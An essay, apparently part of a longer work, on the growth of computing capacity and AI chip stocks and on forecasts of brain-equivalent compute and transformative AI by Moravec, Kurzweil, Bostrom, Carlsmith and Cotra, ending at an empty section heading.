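Falling prices matter for AI only if manufacturers can supply the hardware. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) was the first broad inventory of global computing power. It estimated that general-purpose computers could together carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986.

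They estimated how many devices of each kind existed, multiplied each count by the speed of a typical device, and added up the results. General-purpose computers included PCs, servers, supercomputers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators. A second group covered chips with narrower jobs, such as the controllers in cars and microwave ovens, signal processors in modems, and GPUs. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World’s Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) explains that they counted maximum installed capacity, so a PC that sat idle all day counted in full.

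*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) revised the original study's growth rate for general-purpose computers to 61% a year and put the rate for specialised chips at 86%. General-purpose computers fell from 41% of total computing capacity in 1986 to 3% in 2007. Controllers in cars and appliances provided most of the capacity until the mid-1990s, when GPUs overtook them.

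| Year | Instructions per second, both groups | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 87% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 95% |

Total capacity grew fastest in the seven years during which clock speeds stalled. The figures need some caution, because a GPU instruction is not equivalent to one on a PC's processor. Most GPUs in 2007 were also used only to draw games and windows, and researchers had barely begun to use them for other work. Still, GPUs, which later made modern AI possible, already made up the largest share of the world's computing power years before anyone trained a large model on them.

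### The stock of AI chips

No one has kept the full inventory up to date, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the part that matters most for AI. It estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then converts those counts to H100 equivalents using each chip's peak 8-bit speed. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

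The result counts all chips delivered, including some that wait months for a building or a power connection. It does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired, but this matters little as long as most of the stock is less than two years old. Most of the estimates for individual chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that sales up to the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100 equivalents, compared with over 15 million in the January 2026 estimate, and that the stock tripled during 2025. This implies that buyers added about 13 million that year. If quarterly sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, and the stock would pass 50 million by the end of the year. One sign that growth has continued is that Broadcom, just one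 of Google's suppliers, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

Higher spending explains most of this growth. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips rose 16-fold in 2025 dollars, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. The spending figures for early 2023 leave out some manufacturers, so the true increase was somewhat smaller.

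AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario for the near future of AI, divides the growth differently. It expected the stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and larger numbers of chips a factor of 1.65. The stock has so far stayed close to that forecast.

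Peak speed may understate what newer chips add for some uses. Epoch AI has an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which generate long sequences of steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Owners and renters

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Google as the largest owner. Ownership is also concentrated by country, with about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself.

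OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Together with xAI, they used fewer than 4 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The rest ran their owners' products, served other cloud customers, supported companies' internal research, or were not yet in use.

Renting computing power let OpenAI grow without first building its own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cites the company's own figures for its capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. OpenAI tripled its capacity again in 2025. Its computing power grew faster, by about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly want to own more hardware, and that Anthropic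 planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

Renting chips removes the purchase price as an obstacle for smaller users. Suppose an experiment needs 24,000 hours of work on one chip, and a chip rents for $3 an hour. On one rented chip, the experiment would take almost three years and cost $72,000. If the work divides perfectly, 1,000 rented chips would finish it in a day for the same total cost. Renting more chips can therefore provide a speedup that would otherwise require a faster clock, at no extra cost. The extra chips don't help if the experiment's steps must run one after another.

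AI Impacts estimated that in 2015, renting computing speed in the cloud cost about 100 times as much as getting the same speed from the cheapest hardware a buyer could own. For customers who paid three years in advance, the price of one large Amazon server fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. Competition can affect cloud prices as much as engineering does. Coyle and Hampton found that cloud prices in Britain, adjusted for performance, fell fastest around the end of 2013, when a new competitor entered the market, and have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

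A renter also depends on someone else having chips to spare. When demand exceeds supply, owners can keep their chips for their own products or reserve them for customers who sign long contracts. The total stock is then a poor guide to how much computing a university or a new company can get.

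## Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates for computers as powerful as a brain

For half a century, forecasters have used the falling price of computing to predict when computers would match the human brain. The best known are Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose data Nordhaus later used, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. Their argument has three premises:

1. The human brain does a certain number of operations a second.
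2. By a certain date, a cheap computer will do as many.
3. Human-level AI will follow soon after such computers become cheap.

The end of rapid clock-speed growth mainly affects the second premise. Most of the predicted hardware dates have passed, so that premise is also the easiest to check.

### Moravec's estimates from the eye

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the human visual system with a PDP-10, the computer most AI laboratories then used. A simple operation on a picture, such as subtracting the local average from every point, would take a PDP-10 about 160 seconds for a million points. Moravec assumed that the visual system carries out a thousand such operations on each image and handles ten images a second:

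1,000 × 10 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s

He reduced this to 100,000, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. He assumed that the brain's 40 billion neurons could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and concluded that the whole brain was about a million times as powerful as a PDP-10. He thought $1,000 already bought a computer nearly as good as a PDP-10, and he expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years. A machine as powerful as the brain would then cost about $1 million in 1986.

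This forecast was wrong by a factor of about 10,000. Moravec (1998) recalls in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that a typical mid-1980s workstation cost $10,000 and ran at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), roughly the speed of a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought a hundred of them rather than a million. His starting price was also too low, since 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990.

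Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates changed:

| Year | How he estimated the brain's power | Operations a second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching in neurons and circuits | 10^12 | In ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

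His early dates assumed that a government would pay for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. When no such project appeared, he assumed instead that prices would have to fall, which made the date about four decades later.

The 1998 estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its function and had written programs that did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one such feature, and the retina handles about ten images a second:

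1 million × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. By his counts, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 10^12 instructions per second. He scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger. But he described the retina as less than a square centimetre in area, when a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. With the larger area and his thickness of half a millimetre, the brain has about 2,700 times the volume of the retina, and the estimate drops to about 3 × 10^12. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion, and correcting for that would raise the estimate.

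Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needed about 16,000 instructions for each. Deep Blue therefore did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that share. If the brain did 10^16 operations a second, one could just as easily suppose that Kasparov used a three-thousandth of its power.

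Personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, so they needed a millionfold gain, or 20 doublings, to reach Moravec's estimate for the brain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives the pace at the time as one doubling a year, at which they would reach it in 2017. At one doubling every 18 months it would take until 2027, and at one every two years until 2037. Moravec's forecast of cheap machines in the 2020s therefore left some room for progress to slow down.

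### Kurzweil's count of connections

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted the connections between neurons, using the same figures as in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10^16

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's. Moravec estimated how fast an efficient program would have to run to do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons. Kurzweil counted one calculation for every signal at every connection, whether or not the signal affects the result. He called his figure conservatively high, and the firing rate he assumed probably is high, since most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second on average.

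Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the computing power of a brain by 2010, and $1,000 of computing to match it around 2023. By 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains. His dates assumed that machines would do the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. It is therefore fair to test his forecast against AI chips, but not against ordinary processors.

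In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimates that reproducing the function of every brain region would take about 10^16 calculations a second, and that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19. The date of 2023 applies to the lower estimate.

### The claim that growth accelerates

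Kurzweil's later dates depend on his claim that the growth rate of computing keeps rising. He plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

The 2005 appendix offers an explanation. Suppose that W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and that computing power is proportional to it. Engineers use computers to design better ones, so knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power they have:

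dW/dt = a × W

This is ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate a. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, at some rate g, and that more spending produces knowledge faster:

dW/dt = a × e^(gt) × W

The growth rate is now a × e^(gt), which rises every year. His fit to the twentieth-century data has the same form:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

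In this formula, the doubling time shrinks from 2.2 years in 1950 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025.

The model has no diminishing returns, so in it, doubling the money spent on computing doubles the growth rate, however many easy improvements engineers have already made. The world spent more on computing after 2000 than before, yet price-performance grew more slowly. Nordhaus's figures don't show steady acceleration before 2000 either. In them, growth slowed for decades before it sped up in the mid-1980s. Kurzweil was writing at the end of the fastest period on record, and a curve that bends upwards fits data ending there well.

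The claim still has defenders. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, adds a 2023 AMD graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and finds the trend "essentially unabated". The card offered about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, but Kurzweil's formula gives 1.5 × 10^16 for that date, about 180 times as much. A gap of that size is easy to overlook on a chart that covers more than a century.

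The post contrasts two forecasts for 2030, a tenfold gain if growth is exponential and a thousandfold gain if it keeps accelerating. These require growth of 39% and 168% a year. Epoch AI measured 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is much closer to the lower forecast. One reader, a former chip designer, replied that successive hundredfold gains on Wikipedia's price list had taken six, nine and eleven years. AI Impacts considered that list dubious, but better data also show a slowdown.

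Kurzweil relied on accelerating growth to predict that the "Singularity", a time when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life completely, would come in 2045. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, $1,000 would buy about 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s. Growth of 49% a year from the end of 2025 would give about 2 × 10^17 in 2045, roughly 600 million times less.

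### Bostrom's and Carlsmith's ranges

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combined the two approaches. He used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower figure. He got an upper figure by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result from 2.5 × 10^17 to 10^17. He thought the true value could be much lower but not much higher, because large groups of neurons often fire together to overcome noise, which makes many of their signals redundant.

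Bostrom also defined the trend more carefully than Kurzweil did. He noted that Moore's law was about the density of circuits, and that speed had so far risen with density but might not always do so. He therefore proposed restating the law as growth in computing power per dollar. He thought it had little predictive value beyond about 2012.

The most thorough estimate is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. The first counts the operations needed to imitate the brain's known mechanisms. The second scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. The third derives a ceiling from the brain's energy use. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules,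 so a brain running on 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The fourth compares how much data brains and computers move internally.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Open Philanthropy's shorter account of the work, Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. After two more decades of neuroscience, the central estimate was still between Moravec's and Kurzweil's, and still very uncertain.

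Copying a particular brain in detail could take far more computing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates, which range from 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simplified neurons to 10^25 FLOP/s for a simulation that includes the chemistry of the cells. A machine might match human abilities without emulating a brain.

### What $1,000 buys

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, according to Epoch AI. For 16-bit numbers, dividing by 16 gives the ordinary operations per second that $1,000 buys:

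1,000 × 1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = 8.75 × 10^13 operations a second

This is just short of Moravec's 10^14 and about 1/230 of Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16. The next table gives the price of enough chips to match each estimate. The last column shows when $1,000 would buy that many operations per second if price-performance kept growing by 49% a year, which is doubtful beyond the next few years.

| Estimate of the brain's power | Operations a second | Cost in chips, end of 2025 | Year it would cost $1,000 |
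|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,100 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | $11,000 | 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $230,000 | 2039 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^17 | $1.1 million | 2043 |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10^19 | $110 million | 2055 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | $11 billion | 2066 |

Moravec's forecast of processing speed was therefore very good, and possibly too cautious. His prices were in 1998 dollars, which were worth nearly twice as much as 2025 dollars. Chips for home computers are also better value than the average AI chip, on which Nvidia makes a large profit. A commenter on the post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* pointed out that Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a peak speed of 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The card cost $1,600 at its launch in 2022,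 so $1,000 already bought about 2 × 10^14 operations a second.

On the other hand, the prices again leave out the rest of the computer and its electricity, and the speeds are peak speeds. The units also differ, because Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, while a tensor core can only multiply and add. A hypothetical 16-core processor that completes four instructions per cycle at 5 GHz does 3.2 × 10^11 instructions a second, about 1/300 of his estimate for the brain, so his forecast, taken literally, is far from coming true. The GPU still seems the fairer comparison, because he based his estimate on detecting edges in an image, which is the kind of uniform arithmetic that GPUs do well.

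Memory is much further behind. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores about one byte, so a machine would need 100,000 gigabytes. He argued that enough memory would arrive together with enough speed, because computers have always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. But the fall in DRAM prices slowed after 2012. That much memory would cost $750,000 at the late-2025 price of $7.50 a gigabyte, and $300,000 even at the 2020 price. Disks could hold the data for about $2,000, but they are far too slow to supply the processor. One byte per connection is only a guess, though, and the brain may store much less.

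Forecasts for supercomputers turned out better than Kurzweil's forecast for cheap machines. The comparison uses measured speeds from the TOP500 list:

| Speed | Forecast | First machine to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Bostrom: 2004 to 2008 | IBM's BlueGene/L, 2005 |
| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil: by 2010 | China's Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom: 2015 to 2024 | Summit in the United States, 2018 |

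A laboratory can make up for slow progress in price-performance by spending more, but a forecast for a $1,000 machine depends on price-performance alone. Bostrom also helped his forecast by giving a range of dates based on two growth rates.

Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only if they cost less than people. That threshold is stricter than necessary. Spread over five years, $230,000 of chips costs $46,000 a year before electricity and other equipment, which is comparable to many salaries, and the machine can work around the clock. If the software existed, such a machine could still make economic sense at 230 times the price Kurzweil predicted.

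### Whether the clock-speed limit refutes the argument

Neurons are far slower than chips. If a neuron sends 200 signals a second, a 2 GHz chip completes 10 million cycles in the 5 milliseconds between signals. A person can recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about 100 signals one after another, so the brain must do most of this work in parallel. To match it, a computer needs to perform a very large number of operations each second, but it doesn't need a fast clock. Bostrom concluded in 1998 that many moderately fast processors, connected together, would suffice.

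The stall in clock speed did slow the fall in price, and this probably explains much of Kurzweil's error. In 2001 he explained that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years and that smaller circuits also ran twice as fast, "providing an overall quadrupling of computational power", which is the same as doubling every year. Without the faster clock, the same reasoning gives a doubling every two years. Over the 21 years from the end of 2004 to the end of 2025, the slower rate reduces growth by a factor of about 1,400. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 calculations a second for $1,000 at the end of 2025, roughly 1,300 times the actual figure. The close match between the two factors is partly luck, since shorter number formats and tensor cores raised performance while higher chip prices held it back.

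The slowdown also makes uncertainty about the brain's computing power matter more. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that even a large error in his estimate would shift the date by relatively few years. By his formula, going from 10^16 to 10^19 takes less than nine years, but at 49% growth a year it takes 17.

Clock speed matters for work that must be done in sequence. Kurzweil imagined scientists whose minds run a thousand times as fast as a person's, and later a million times, so that an hour would bring a century of progress. Adding chips does not provide this speed. At 350 tokens a second, about the highest rate in CoreWeave's test of Nvidia's Rubin, a language model writes roughly 100 times as fast as a person speaks. Faster memory and better software can raise this rate, but a million times human speed would be very hard to reach with clocks near 2 GHz. The limit on clock speed is therefore a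 much better objection to Kurzweil's predictions about what follows human-level AI than to his argument that hardware makes such AI possible.

### The objection that hardware does not supply the software

Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, rejected the last premise. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers might already be fast enough with the right programs, but he acknowledged that the shortest path could well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

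McCarthy also proposed a test. If speed is all that's missing, a slow computer should be able to do the task slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds to process one picture as fully as a person does, and a newer model would need 32,000, or about nine hours. Moravec should therefore have been able to demonstrate machine vision in 1976 by leaving a program to run overnight.

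This objection is a good one against anyone who already has the right program and only wants to run it faster. It is weaker if researchers must find the program by experiment, or if a machine has to learn it from examples. At nine hours per picture, one pass through a million pictures would take about a thousand years. In 2012, a neural network that had learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its developers had trained it on two graphics cards in under a week. However good their ideas, they could not have done this with the computers of 1976.

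Moravec's later writing relies on learning in this way. He noted that a human genome contains a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so a brain must acquire most of its organisation by learning. He saw software shift towards learning too, as computers got faster. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used features designed by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples took over. His 2000 essay *ripples and puddles* describes the view that existing hardware was sufficient as potentially plausible for reasoning, but calls it "preposterous" for sight and hearing, which involve megabytes of raw data every second.

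Moravec attributed AI's slow start to the computing power available to each program, which barely grew from 1960 to 1990. Computers became vastly cheaper over that period, but research groups multiplied and their budgets shrank. The typical AI program ran on a $10 million machine in the mid-1960s and on a $10,000 workstation in the late 1980s, and both machines ran at about 1 MIPS. By this account, three decades of disappointing results are weak evidence of what happens when AI programs get more computing power.

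The best-known reply to Kurzweil is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that software for human-level intelligence would first require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which does not grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in explaining the brain reveals complications that make the next advance harder. AI programs of the time also seemed to support their argument, since each worked in a narrow area and failed outside it.

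Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, drew the opposite lesson from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first and later held them back. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, two general methods, search and learning, eventually did better, and they keep improving as computing power grows. If Sutton is right, researchers need a method that learns, along with enough data and computing, but do not have to understand how people think.

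AI's record up to 2026 supports Sutton on the main point. Language models learn by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text, and the same general approach has produced systems that converse, write software and solve difficult mathematics problems, without anyone first having to work out a theory of human cognition. Kurzweil's preferred route, in which tiny robots scan the brain from inside so that engineers can copy its design, has contributed nothing to these systems. Nearly all of today's models are trained by backpropagation, a method that adjusts each weight according to its share of the error, which Bostrom expected would not work well for large networks.

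Allen and Greaves were right that hardware alone does not produce intelligence. A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005, and a single Nvidia chip did so in 2017 in 16-bit arithmetic. Neither came close to human abilities with the programs of its day. Progress after that needed far more data and new designs, such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. These improvements came as computing power grew, so we can't tell from AI's record alone how much each contributed. Cheap computing also made it possible to test new designs, which makes their contributions even harder to separate from that of computing power.

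Kurzweil and Moravec both allowed some time for developing the software. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029, six years after his date for the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040, at least ten years after he expected the hardware to be affordable. Neither date has arrived, but one of Moravec's intermediate forecasts has failed. He expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, but no company sold such a machine that year.

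The argument also leaves out the large amount of computing it takes to produce a human-level program. The brain's speed is only a rough guide to how fast a computer must be to run one. Moravec noticed the difference in 1998. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results into every robot. In the same paper, he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when millions of real humans were available. Because a trained program can be copied, companies now have good reason to spend billions of dollars on a single training cluster.

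## The biological anchors report and forecasts from training compute

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when a cheap computer would run as fast as a brain. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s was Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). It estimated when a developer could pay for the computation needed to train "transformative AI", which Cotra defined as a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

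Training a model takes far more computation than running it. The chips for a machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considered probably enough to match the brain, cost about $11,000 at the end of 2025. That machine would need about ten years to perform the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which fell far short of human abilities.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains in his summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, that the cost of training a model depends on its size and the type of task. A bigger model does more arithmetic for each example it learns from, and a million tries at an hour-long task cost more than a million tries at a one-second task. In 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars. Cotra asked when cheaper chips,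 better algorithms and bigger budgets would make such a training run affordable.

### Six estimates of the training needed

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists them in a 2022 summary of the report:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
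|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Network with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^37 | 20% |
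| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 operations, which is 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra moved the median far above that, because human inventions are usually less efficient than natural ones and because AI systems trained with about that much computation had not transformed anything. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. A total of 10^41 operations over 600 million years works out to roughly 5,000 per second per creature.

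Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural network anchors. They depend on the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months for running a research project. Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the report, where the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000.

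### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is the computation the model needs for each second of data, which Cotra assumed to be about 10^16 operations, or ten times what the brain uses. The second is the horizon length, which is about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours, at the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The third is the number of training examples, for which the report's central figure is about 22 trillion.

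10^16 × 32,000 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^33 FLOP

The report combines wide ranges instead of single values, and its median for this anchor is somewhat higher, at 3 × 10^34.

The second half of the model estimates what a developer could afford. Cotra assumed that:

- the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, starting from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, until it had fallen a millionfold;
- better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years;
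- spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

By 2045, both the price and the algorithms would have improved about a thousandfold (taking 2.5 years for the algorithms as well). Spending would have reached its ceiling, which is about $440 billion if the American economy grows by 3% a year:

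$440 billion × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × 1,000 ≈ 4 × 10^34

This is just above the median for the medium horizon, so on that anchor the chance that someone could afford the training by 2045 is slightly over half. The full model repeats this for every anchor and every year:

probability by a given year = sum of (weight × chance that the anchor's requirement is affordable)

A crude estimate for 2045 counts the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors as fully met, half of the medium-horizon anchor as met, and the other two as out of reach. That gives 5 + 15 + 10 + 15 = 45%. The full model gives probabilities of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

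The forecast already accounts for the end of rapid clock-speed growth, because Cotra based the price trend on the years after the stall. Her millionfold limit on that trend would not take effect until about 2070. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The crude calculation partly supports this. If the price of computation did not fall after 2020, the developer of 2045 could afford only 4 × 10^31 FLOP, and the 45% would shrink to perhaps 12%. But removing progress in algorithms instead would have exactly the same effect, so the forecast depended just as much on an assumption that Cotra had studied far less.

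### The revision of 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 60% probability that it would arrive by 2050.

Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would only need to automate most of the work of AI developers. If such systems made AI research ten times as fast, the ten years of work still needed to automate the rest of science would take one year. Programming also seemed learnable from short examples, which made the anchors that required less compute more plausible. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a language model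 scaled up to roughly brain size would be enough.

Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Corrections by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 raised her estimate nearly tenfold. At her rate of price improvement, that equals eight years of hardware progress, but it moves her forecast date by only two to four years because algorithms also improve and budgets also grow.

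The report assumed that the data needed for training grow with the 0.8th power of a model's size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found, with a language model called Chinchilla, that data should grow in direct proportion to size. Cotra concluded that a brain-sized model would need more training than she had thought. A reader objected that a better training method can't make AI harder to build, since anyone could still use the old one. They disagreed about whether to hold size or performance fixed. The finding raises the compute needed if a human-level model must be as big as a brain, but lowers it if the model only has to reach a certain level of performance, because a smaller model trained on more data can reach that level with less compute. Developers have since treated performance as the target, and they train much smaller models on much more text than the rules of 2020 recommended.

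### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which presents his objection as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on the available hardware, what researchers know, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Only the first can be read off a graph, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast.

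Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the anchors to an obviously bad argument, which predicts human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts because the brain runs on about that much power. Brains and chips use energy too differently for that comparison to mean anything, and in his view they use computation just as differently. Slow neurons force the brain to work in parallel, whereas a fast processor can do operations one after another and may therefore need fewer of them in total. Clock speed therefore matters in a way that Cotra's model leaves out, although AI developers have so far made little use of this advantage because they train on massively parallel GPUs.

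Yudkowsky also thought that estimates based on the most efficient method known today would usually be too high, because researchers look for more efficient methods and keep what they learn. He noted that a median forecast 30 years away matched an old joke that AI forecasts always put success 30 years in the future.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the weaknesses that critics have pointed out but still finds the method useful. He thinks it shows roughly when brute force would become affordable. Developers may well find something cheaper first, so the date works as a loose upper bound. He acknowledges that even this bound assumes someone will find a way to give a model huge numbers of tries at the tasks that matter, which could be prohibitively difficult.

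This defends the method well but the headline figure poorly, because if 2050 is roughly the latest date one should expect, the median should be well before then. The 20-watt comparison proves less than Yudkowsky claimed. It shows that similarity to the brain is not enough to justify an anchor, but by 2020 there was other evidence that computation mattered. Language models had improved steadily and predictably as developers used more computation, whereas their abilities have no such regular relationship with power consumption.

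### The assumptions compared with the record

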